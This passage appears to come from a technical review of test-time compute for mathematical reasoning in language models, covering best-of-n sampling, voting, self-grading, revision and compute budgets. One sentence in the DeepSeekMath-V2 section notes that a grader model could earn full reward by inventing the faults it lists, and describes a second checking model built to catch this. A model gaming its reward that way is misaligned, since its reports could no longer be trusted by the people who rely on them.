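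GPT-5 came first with an average of 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3, and the other four models scored between 2.9 and 7. GPT-5 wrote 768 proofs and submitted 24 of them, which cost about $200.

The average doesn't show how much results varied between problems. GPT-5 averaged 6.8 points on problem 5 and 5.3 on problem 4, but zero on problems 2 and 6. No model scored on problem 6. The graders marked only the proof that won each bracket, so a low score could mean that all 32 proofs failed or that the judge discarded a good one.

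The only evidence on the rest of the pool comes from one grader, who looked through some of the unselected proofs. Many were very weak, and the grader estimated that scores would probably have fallen below 10% without selection. If that is about right, the bracket raised scores a great deal, but the estimate is one person's impression of a subset. The same grader noticed that some discarded proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, which is mildly reassuring about the judges' choices.

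### Grading each proof 64 times

Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 both to write proofs and to grade them. As a grader, it lists a proof's faults and marks it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (a fatal flaw). Unlike ProofGrader, it needs no reference solution. It learned from proofs that experts had marked, so it could earn full reward by giving the right mark even if it invented the faults. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the mark. By that model's ratings, the average quality of the gradings rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks.

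For the hardest problems, the system searches as follows:

1. It writes 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 gradings.
2. It takes the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and pairs each with eight of its gradings, favouring those that found a fault.
3. It writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs and adds the new proofs to the pool.
4. It repeats the selection and revision up to 16 times, or stops when a proof passes all 64 gradings.

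A problem that runs to the limit produces more than 8,000 proofs. If each is graded 64 times, the total is over half a million gradings.

Human experts marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

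The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On that Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The team published the model after all three contests and took its training problems from an online archive of olympiads, so some leakage is possible.

Requiring 64 passes is an attempt to get from a fallible grader the reliability that Lean has by construction. It works better when flaws are easier to detect. If the grader detects a particular flaw in 10% of readings, and the readings are independent, a proof with that flaw passes all 64 about once in 850 tries. If it detects the flaw in 1% of readings, the proof passes 53% of the time. Even a one-in-850 error has several chances to occur in a search that writes 8,000 proofs and stops at the first one that passes. The rule also rejects many correct proofs, since a grader that wrongly reports a flaw in 1% of readings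 would block 47% of them.

The experts' marks suggest that the rule worked on these contests. The fully solved problems were ones where a proof passed all 64 gradings, and on the others the model usually found real faults in its own work.

Shao and colleagues also tested how much revision helps. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, they ran 32 independent threads per problem and let each thread revise its proof up to seven times. The average thread's score rose substantially with more revisions, and the proof that the model itself rated highest of the 32 scored well above the average. More threads and more revisions therefore both seem to help, but the scores came from the team's own grader, which had also supplied the rewards for training the proof writer.

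DeepSeek-R1-0528, an earlier model from the same company, scored 2.9 points on the 2025 IMO with best-of-32, and DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 35. The newer system also had different training, a better grader and repeated revision, so the difference in scores does not isolate the effect of its far larger number of samples.

### The gold-medal systems of 2025

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores on that year's IMO. Neither system used Lean (Willison, 2025), so both relied on natural-language reasoning and human marking.

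Google's system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, and Luong and Lockhart (2025) presented its result as official in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. In a passage that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes, the company describes "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Plain best-of-n chooses one solution instead of combining several, so even this description doesn't fit it.

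OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, as graded by three former medallists. Its developers told Scientific American that they had extended the model's thinking from minutes to hours and that the gains surprised them. On the hardest problem, the model's output stated that it had no solution, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. This ability is useful in a system without a formal checker, because otherwise a larger pool of candidate proofs makes it more likely that a wrong one gets through. Neither company published how many chains its system ran on each problem.

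*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also reports a claim that the public Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the problems with general prompts and a series of added steps, though a critic complained that the team had only outlined those steps. The same model had averaged 13.3 points with best-of-32. If the claim is right, much of the apparent coverage limit came from the procedure, and checking and revising could get past it where another 32 fresh attempts might not have.

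### Proofs of research problems

Research problems are harder to grade than olympiad problems because there is no marking scheme and few people can follow the argument. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten unpublished lemmas from their own papers as a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of those from Google's Aletheia appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's.

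In a second round, the best score was six or seven out of ten. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, it came from a system built around a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" of other companies' models when it got stuck, at significant cost.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems, the largest test so far. The model had attempted about 4,000, according to *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to check than a general proof.

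Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts (42%) in Lean. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch looks small for some results. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement of the October result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. An outsider has replicated the check.

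By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. Signal Desk traces the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches. Few people can have read most of the papers in four days, so those counts are minimums. An error in one paper can also undermine others that rely on it. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and the proof relies on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three papers had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the full proof would have a 73% chance of being right.

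### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all the results. Scientific American, as relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), contrasts this with the company's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which took 10,000 cooperating agents and millions of dollars of computing. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

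So a strong model can settle hundreds of research problems without thousands of parallel attempts at each, which is good evidence that one long effort can be effective. But OpenAI published no comparison of one long effort with many independent ones on the same problems, so the results don't show that one long effort is better for the same amount of computation.

The phrase "a single agent" is also compatible with a lot of sampling. An agent that works for hours can try an approach, drop it and start again, and the summaries published with ten of the results describe several attempts by the model at each problem. The phrase doesn't specify how many agents failed on a problem before one succeeded. If OpenAI ran each problem once, 372 out of 4,000 is a single-sample success rate of 9%. If it ran each problem five times and counted any success, 9% is coverage at five samples, and the success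 rate for one attempt is lower.

It is equally unclear how the published results were selected from the pool of outputs. For the manuscripts without a certificate, the selection was not based on a Lean check. Measuring how good the selection was would require knowing how many of the roughly 3,600 other attempts ended in a proof that looked finished, and how many of those proofs were wrong.

The zeta function result is an exception to the three-hour average, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more compute. Their cost estimate implies that 4,000 ordinary runs would cost $0.4 million to $4 million if failed runs cost as much as successful ones. That total may be in the same range as the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort on one problem. A second ordinary run on the unsolved problems would help show whether they need a bigger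 effort or just another try.

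## What makes samples usefully different

A second attempt at a problem helps only if it can reach a different answer from the first. Some differences between chains raise coverage by giving the model a chance to find a correct solution it would otherwise miss. Others only spread the wrong chains over more answers, which doesn't change coverage but lets the correct answer win with fewer votes.

### Variety can raise coverage and ruin the vote

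Suppose a team has two prompts for a model. With prompt A, each chain has a 20% chance of solving any problem in one half of a benchmark and no chance on the other half. Prompt B does the reverse. Single-sample accuracy is 10% with either prompt or an even mix of the two. But with enough samples, the mix can produce a correct chain for every problem, while either prompt alone can do so for at most half of them.

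The mix's effect on voting depends on whether the two prompts lead to the same mistakes. Suppose that with either prompt, 15% of the chains on every problem end in one tempting wrong answer and the other wrong chains scatter across many answers. In the mix, 10% of the chains on every problem reach the correct answer. If both prompts lead to the same wrong answer, it keeps its 15% share and wins every large vote. If they lead to different ones, each gets only 7.5%, and the correct answer wins.

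| Source of the chains | Coverage, 8 samples | Coverage, 32 samples | Voting ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A only | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Both prompts, same tempting answer | 59% | 97% | 0% |
| Both prompts, different tempting answers | 59% | 97% | 100% |

Real prompts differ far less than these, but the same two effects apply. A system with a proof checker or a very good scorer gains from both mixes, while one that votes gains only when the mix dilutes the wrong answers more than the correct one.

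### How many independent samples a pool is worth

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that resemble one another, such as several people from one household. If $n$ samples have correlation $\rho$, they carry as much information about an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent samples. With $\rho = 0.3$, eight samples are worth 2.6, and no number of samples is worth more than $1/\rho$, or 3.3. Writers on sampling have applied this formula to language models in two ways that are easy to confuse, because the value of $\rho$ depends on whether it is measured across a benchmark or within one problem.

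Across a benchmark, $\rho$ is large even if the model's attempts are perfectly independent. Pick a random problem and look at two attempts. If one is correct, the problem is probably easy, so the other is probably correct too. With mean success rate $s$ and success rates $p_i$ on the individual problems, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{s(1-s)}$$

Bay and Yearick computed the correlation between samples of the same problem, using the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues released. They found values from 0.41 to 0.61 for the two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH. By the effective-sample-size formula, 10,000 samples with correlations in this range give about as much information as two independent samples.

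Those two samples measure the model's accuracy on problems of that kind. Llama-3-8B's single-sample accuracy on 128 MATH problems was 27%, with $\rho = 0.48$. One sample per problem gives a 95% margin of error of about 7.7 points, and 10,000 samples per problem reduce it only to 5.3. Sampling 256 problems once each would do nearly as well, with a margin of 5.4 points. The earlier four-point margin for 120 answers on one year's AIME assumed that the answers were independent. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the margin for predicting the model's accuracy on another year's exam would be about six points.

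Within a single problem, the correlation between chains is close to zero. Bay and Yearick measured it at 0.0007 across five runs of Llama-3.2-1B, which makes 256 attempts at one problem worth about 217 independent ones. Yet voting with that model stopped improving at about 64 samples. The formula can't explain this, because $\rho$ measures only whether chains are right or wrong together, and a vote also depends on whether the wrong chains agree on an answer. Even if the chains are fully independent, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong.

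The benchmark figure is therefore a poor predictor of how much voting helps. A $\rho$ of 0.5 would suggest that a third vote adds almost nothing, but DeepSeek-R1 gained almost 12 points from its first eight votes.

### Mixed prompts in the third AIMO contest

Nitarach (2026), an entrant in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad contest, reports the largest set of controlled runs on this question in *Model Capability Dominates*. Nitarach tried to lower $\rho$, the correlation between voters' errors in the formula above, by giving voters different strategies.

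The system had one H100 graphics processor and five hours for 50 problems, which left under six minutes for each. It ran eight chains at once from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, at temperature 1. The chains could write and run Python code. Once four of them agreed on an answer, the system cancelled the rest. It then chose the final answer by a vote that gave confident chains more weight.

| Set-up | Score out of 50 |
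|---|---|
| Eight chains, standard prompt | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| Five standard, three with other strategies | 40 |
| Three standard, five with other strategies | 40 |
| Two chains on each of four strategies | 38 |
| All eight start from small cases | 37 |
| All eight work backwards | 39 |
| All eight classify the problem first | 36 |
| All eight write code first | 41, 38 and 34 |
| All eight write equations first | 39 |
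| gpt-oss-20b, eight chains, standard prompt | 35, 28 and 30 (average 31.0) |
| gpt-oss-20b, 32 chains | 26 |

Nitarach concludes that every change of prompt fails and that more diversity steadily lowers the score, but the scores support only a weaker claim. The 21 standard runs ranged from 34 to 42 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and most of the alternatives had only one run. The three mixtures average 39.3, the same as the standard prompt. If they share a single true effect, a gain or loss of about two problems would fit these results equally well, but a large gain would not fit.

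The strategies were also weaker than the standard prompt when all eight chains used them, so mixing them in had to make up for that loss before it could help. The "write code first" prompt scored 41 in one run, which looked like the best result of the study, but two repeats averaged 36, so a single run can easily be misleading.

The choice of model mattered much more. With the same eight chains, gpt-oss-20b scored about eight points less than gpt-oss-120b. Giving it 32 chains didn't help, because the chains shared the same processor and each had less time. The share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52%, and the score fell to 26. That is a single run, and the eight-chain scores varied over a seven-point range, but the drop in accuracy per attempt makes the decline believable.

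### A correlation estimate that cannot vary

To explain why the mixtures failed, Nitarach estimated the correlation on individual problems. If $v$ of $N$ chains are correct and $\hat{p} = v/N$, the estimator is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-\hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

All 19 estimates were negative. The paper takes this as evidence that wrong answers already vary from sample to sample, leaving no correlation for different prompts to remove.

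The estimator can't come out any other way. Putting $v/N$ for $\hat{p}$ in the numerator gives

$$\frac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-\frac{v^2}{N^2} = -\frac{v(N-v)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

and the denominator is $v(N-v)/N^2$, so the $v$ cancels and

$$\hat\rho = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

whatever the chains did. The published values match: −0.500 for three chains, −0.250 for five, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for 16. The reason is that the formula estimates the success rate from the same chains whose correlation it is measuring. If three of eight chains are correct, then setting one correct chain aside leaves two correct among seven, which is below three in eight. This shortfall appears in any pool with at least one right and one wrong chain.

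The estimates therefore carry no information about the samples. The scores in the table don't depend on these estimates, and neither does the near-zero correlation that Bay and Yearick found by comparing separate runs. Even a valid estimate near zero wouldn't show that the chains' wrong answers differ from one another, because the estimate is the same whichever wrong answers they give.

The contest's hosts also measured coverage for gpt-oss-120b. On the private problems it was about 45.5 out of 50 at 20 samples (95% interval 43 to 48) and about 49 at 100. The 20-sample figure is 6.2 problems above the average voting score and 3.5 above the best run. Nitarach attributes the whole difference to correct answers that lost the vote, but part of it must come from comparing coverage at 20 samples with votes among eight.

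### Temperature

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to vary samples, but it also makes each chain more likely to take a bad step. In the same AIMO study, the scores at temperatures of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 were 38, 40, 39.3 and 37. Only the score at 1.0 averages several runs, so the differences are within the noise, though scores may fall at the highest temperature. At 0.5, the even mix of four strategies scored 36, against 38 for the standard prompt, even though mixed prompts should help most at a low temperature, where the chains differ least.

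Coverage seems to tolerate higher temperatures than voting does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, tested GPT-4o-mini on a programming benchmark at temperatures from 0 to 1.4, and coverage generally rose with temperature. A wrong chain does no harm when a test suite finds a correct one. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the olympiad scores, though.

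Bay and Yearick have specified an experiment that would settle part of this question, but left it for others to run. It uses at least 200 problems, with 256 attempts at each problem for every combination of temperature and prompts. They predict that settings with more scattered answers will have a higher voting ceiling.

Some teams vary the model itself. An earlier method added random noise to a model's weights thousands of times, kept the 50 variants that did best on 200 practice problems, and took a vote among them. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that the weights need not change. Each of their variants added a fixed random bonus or penalty to the score of every token in the vocabulary and always picked the token with the highest total.

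On MATH-500, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3% with a single chain that always takes the top token. An ordinary vote at temperature 0.7 scored 77.7%, the vote among noisy models 80.7%, and the vote among biased ones 81.3%. Plain sampling and voting therefore produced most of the gain, and the last 3.6 points required running 1,000 biases on the practice problems first. Dufour and colleagues also found that tuning the temperature on the test problems, instead of fixing it at 0.7, would have added at most four points to OLMo's voting scores but up to 16.9 points for weaker models.

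### Varying the prompt

Wang, Chen and colleagues also directly tested the effect of varying the prompt. Before each attempt, a model wrote an idea for solving the problem, and the program added it to the prompt. GPT-4o-mini made 100 attempts at each MATH problem this way.

| Source of the ideas | Coverage at 100 samples |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 76% |
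| Four different models | 79% |

Only relevant ideas helped. Suggestions about unrelated topics, such as baking, did not, and neither did repeating the question word for word. On a programming benchmark, adding a nonsense poem to the prompt left coverage at 82%. This supports the view that variety helps when it is in the approach rather than the wording.

The paper's "best-of-N" measure is actually coverage, since it counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. Its test with a model as judge is not much stricter, because on MATH it counts a problem as solved if any of the ten highest-scored solutions is correct. Under majority voting on MATH, the ideas gave no consistent gain, as one would expect if they introduce rare correct answers without making them common.

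According to their theory, varying the prompt lowers the share of problems that a model never solves, provided that each varied prompt does almost as well on its own as the ordinary one. The strategies in the AIMO study did not clearly meet this condition.

An older result suggests the opposite. Naik, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs*, asked a model to name methods for solving a type of problem, such as working backwards or elimination. They paired some of these with personas ("thinking like Alan Turing"), ran each chosen prompt once at temperature 0, and took a vote among the answers. On the counting and probability questions in MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 31.9% with one chain, 38.2% with an ordinary vote among five, and 44.9% with the vote among varied prompts. GPT-4 rose from 62.2% with one chain to 79.1% with the vote among varied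 prompts.

Variety did help the vote here, but part of the gain may come from better prompts, because Naik and colleagues tried the combinations on a small validation set and kept the best ones. The models also predate reasoning training, so they may have needed more help choosing an approach.

### Mixing different models

Different models are more likely than different prompts to make different mistakes. Komiyama and colleagues mix them by choosing a model at random for each chain, with fixed probabilities $w_i$. If model $i$ gives answer $a$ with probability $p_{i,a}$, a large vote returns

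$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\, p_{i,a}$$

Mixing samples from several models can raise the accuracy that voting approaches as the number of samples grows. The accuracy of a single sample still can't exceed that of the best model, because the mixture's accuracy is a weighted average of the models' accuracies.

On AIME 2025, a vote over many chains got 27 of the 30 problems right with GPT-OSS-20B and 25 with Phi-4-reasoning. Combining the two models' votes, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, got 28. On the problem this added, GPT-OSS-20B reached the correct answer in 16% of its chains, but one wrong answer was more common. Phi-4-reasoning reached the correct answer in 30% of its chains, more often than any other answer. On three other problems, Phi-4-reasoning's most common answer was wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B had enough weight to outvote it. Neither model solved the fifteenth problem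 in a combined 245 attempts, so no weighting could help.

The extra problem lowered single-sample accuracy by about three points. Finding good weights also requires problems with known answers. Komiyama and colleagues tested whether weights carry over by fitting them on AIME 2024 and applying them to AIME 2025, for all 165 ways of choosing three models out of 11. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 cases and did worse in the other 59. Because the 106 cases include ties, this is modest support for mixing.

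Ma and Zhang tested whether mixing two models works better than using the stronger one alone. They took the earlier 16-chain vote and added eight chains from a second model, the helper. When enough of the eight agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the vote's. The table shows accuracy on their 150 contest problems when five of the eight had to agree.

| Model that votes | Helper | Vote alone | Vote with helper | Stronger model alone, 16 chains |
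|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

Adding chains from a stronger model raised the weak model's accuracy, but using the stronger model alone would have done at least as well. Eight chains from Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.0%, slightly more than the same eight combined with 16 from the 8B model. Only one pair in the table beat its stronger member, by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 4.4). Adding chains from a weaker model to those of either stronger model lowered accuracy by up to two points.

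The two studies are compatible. Models of similar strength may gain a problem or two from each other, while a weak model mostly adds noise. In Shen and Yao's theory, if a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one, sampling more chains from it won't reverse that, but adding a different model can. When they used three outside models to settle disagreements within a small Qwen3 model's reasoning, accuracy rose on most of their benchmarks but not on MATH, where the small model already scored about 97%. At least one of the outside models was many times larger than the Qwen3 models, so the gains on the other benchmarks may come as much from the outside models' strength as from their variety.

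Errors are also correlated across different models. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine verdicts together give about as much information as two independent ones. Some of that correlation probably comes from cases that are hard for every judge, as with the earlier benchmark figures.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions

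Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples solutions to a problem, and training makes the ones with correct answers more likely. This could leave the model with fewer ways of solving a problem, which would reduce the benefit of sampling it hundreds of times.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. With one sample, the trained models were ahead, in some cases by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of samples, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 samples.

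The success rates on individual problems show how this happens. After training, more problems had a success rate near 1, fewer had a low rate such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had a rate of exactly zero. In an invented example with two problems, the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The trained model's accuracy on one attempt is 45%, against 15.5% for the base model, but its coverage never passes 50%. The base model's coverage overtakes it at eight samples and reaches 96% at 256.

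Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were five of six and four of six, which are similar, though the samples are small.

Raising the trained model's temperature to match the randomness of the base model's output closed only a little of the gap. Sharper token probabilities, which a user could undo, therefore account for only part of the loss. Training on 32 samples per problem instead of eight also helped slightly, but the base model still ended up ahead.

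This loss may not matter much for a system that votes. If the base model solves a problem only 1% of the time, a vote would almost certainly return a wrong answer, and training makes the correct answer more common on the problems that a vote can win. The narrowing matters more where a proof checker or a strong selector could have picked out the rare success. This is an inference from the success rates that Yue and colleagues reported, because they measured coverage and not voting.

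They found one kind of training that did widen coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every number of samples. A reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), builds on the same idea. Its method samples the model repeatedly to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Accuracy at one sample and coverage at 256 both rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

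The new solutions come from the teacher, so the result fits the original finding, even though the title reads as a rebuttal. That finding was that reinforcement learning alone mostly redistributes probability among solutions the model could already produce. The FrontierMath gains since October 2025 don't show whether this still holds at the scale of the leading laboratories, because they combine the effects of reinforcement learning with those of larger models, better data and other changes.

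Other researchers reward variety itself. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes DiScO, a method that teaches a model to recognize its own patterns of thinking and reinforces distinct solution paths, both in training and when the model answers. The method was motivated by a comparison of models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, in which those with more varied reasoning tended to be more accurate.

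This correlation could arise simply because stronger models are better at everything, including finding alternative approaches. The paper counters that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it counts as a stronger model, did not consistently beat a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in accuracy or variety on a 2023 contest. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before reasoning models and may just be the weaker of the two at competition mathematics.

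## Dividing a fixed compute budget

Every chain costs tokens, so a system with a fixed budget has to choose how many chains to draw, how long to let each one run and how much to spend on choosing among them. The total is

$$B = nL + S$$

where $n$ is the number of chains, $L$ their average length in tokens and $S$ the tokens spent on selection. A budget of 64,000 tokens pays for 64 chains of 1,000 tokens, eight chains of 8,000, or four chains of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens of checking. A majority vote only counts answers, so its $S$ is practically zero.

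Two ways of dividing the same compute budget can take very different amounts of time. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, therefore count total tokens and sequential tokens separately. Sequential tokens are those a system must write one after another, so for parallel chains their number is the length of the longest chain. Eight parallel chains of 8,000 tokens and one chain of 64,000 use the same compute, but the single chain takes eight times as long.

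### What another sample buys

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) measured accuracy and token use for small open models. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, which predates reasoning models, wrote 16 chains for each of 150 MATH-500 problems, averaging 536 tokens per chain. Mirzaei then computed the results of smaller votes from random subsets of the 16 chains.

| Chains per problem | Tokens per problem | Accuracy of the vote | Extra tokens for each extra problem solved |
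|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536 | 67.9% | |
| about 5 | 2,627 | 73.0% | 41,000 |
| about 8 | 4,335 | 73.7% | 240,000 |
| 16 | 8,578 | 74.4% | 610,000 |

A single attempt uses about 790 tokens per problem solved. The last eight chains use nearly 800 times as many tokens for each additional problem solved. They raise accuracy by only 0.7 points, or one problem out of 150, so the last figure in the table is very rough, but the flattening agrees with the voting curves for other models.

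The number of samples worth drawing depends on the model. On the same problems, the 3-billion-parameter version gained 3.2 points when the number of chains doubled from about eight to 16, which took roughly 140,000 tokens for each extra problem solved.

### More chains or longer ones

In an early study of this choice, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to read up to four of its earlier answers and write a better one. With a budget of 128 answers per MATH problem, the system could draw 128 independent answers, write one sequence of 128 revisions, or split the budget into, for example, eight sequences of 16. A trained scorer then picked the answer to return.

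The best mix of parallel and sequential attempts depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them. On the easier levels, a single sequence of revisions did best, which makes sense if the first answer is usually nearly right. On harder ones, a combination of the two did best. Choosing the mix by difficulty could beat best-of-n with a quarter of the compute, 64 answers instead of 256. No method helped much on the hardest problems.

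That saving does not include the compute used to estimate how hard each problem is. The team drew 2,048 samples per problem for this, eight times the 256 answers in the comparison. They acknowledge the omission and treat the result as showing what good allocation could achieve.

Reasoning models revise their work within one chain, so the choice is between a longer chain and more chains. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, repeatedly adding "Wait" to make them think for longer, as described earlier. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

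Ghosal and colleagues also sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and found that the answers became more scattered as the thinking grew longer. They explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model. If the answers cluster in the wrong place, spreading them out at first makes more of them correct, but spreading them too widely leaves few correct. When they divided a 16,000-token budget among independent chains and took a vote, accuracy was up to 22% higher than with one long chain.

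This is good evidence against forcing a model to continue after it has finished, but weaker evidence against long chains in general, because a model that generates 16,000 tokens on a hard problem without being forced to may be using them well.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested s1.1-32B, another open reasoning model, on MATH-500 and found that longer chains gave higher accuracy than voting for the same number of tokens. Their chains ran to at most 8,192 tokens, about half the length at which accuracy had collapsed in the other study, so the two results can both be right. Voting, however, reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

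### Models that do better with short chains

Agarwal and colleagues sampled eight open models on AIME and GPQA without setting the length of the chains, then compared each model's short and long chains for the same problems. For DeepSeek-R1, short chains were right more often on both easy problems (95% against 72%) and hard ones (61% against 48%). Qwen3-32B also did better with short chains on easy problems, but on hard ones its long chains were right 45% of the time, against 22% for its short ones. They call models like DeepSeek-R1 short-horizon and models like Qwen3-32B long-horizon.

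If short chains are better, a system can start several chains and return the answer from the first one to finish. The table compares this method with a vote among all eight chains on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The waiting times are averages that also include GPQA.

| Model | Solved by the vote | Solved by the first to finish | Sequential tokens, vote | Sequential tokens, first to finish |
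|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (short-horizon) | 49 | 47 | 14,600 | 6,400 |
| QwQ-32B (short-horizon) | 49 | 45 | 18,300 | 9,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (long-horizon) | 49 | 46 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Qwen3-32B (long-horizon) | 51 | 24 | 19,300 | 3,500 |

Agarwal and colleagues recommend voting among as many chains as possible when compute is plentiful. When it is scarce, they recommend returning the first chain to finish for short-horizon models and drawing a single chain for long-horizon ones. Among the long-horizon models, Qwen3-32B lost more accuracy than the short-horizon models did when the first chain to finish was returned, but GPT-OSS-120B did not.

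The method saves time more clearly than it saves compute. For QwQ-32B, the paper reports 10,400 total tokens for the first chain to finish and 106,000 for the vote. But if eight chains run side by side until one finishes at 9,600 tokens, together they write about 77,000, a little over a quarter fewer than the vote.

The lengths also don't show how accurate a model would be if a developer made it think for less time. A chain may be long because the model got stuck, in which case cutting it short would not make the answer correct.

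### Revising an answer or starting again

Mirzaei also tested methods in which a model criticizes its own work. Each one uses several times as many tokens as a single chain, so Mirzaei compared it with a vote among as many chains as the same tokens would buy. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
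| Three rounds of criticizing and rewriting | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Three rounds of reflecting and retrying | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Eight chains, and the model picks the best | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

One chain that always took the most probable token also scored 66.7%, so the rounds of criticism used nearly five times as many tokens without improving accuracy. Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons across three model sizes and two benchmarks. No method reliably beat the vote in any of them, and in ten the method was reliably worse, although only two of those ten results passed a stricter correction for the number of comparisons.

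One version of the reflection method let the model decide when to retry. It looked better on the smallest model, but only because that model judged every first answer correct and never retried. Its score was therefore that of a single chain.

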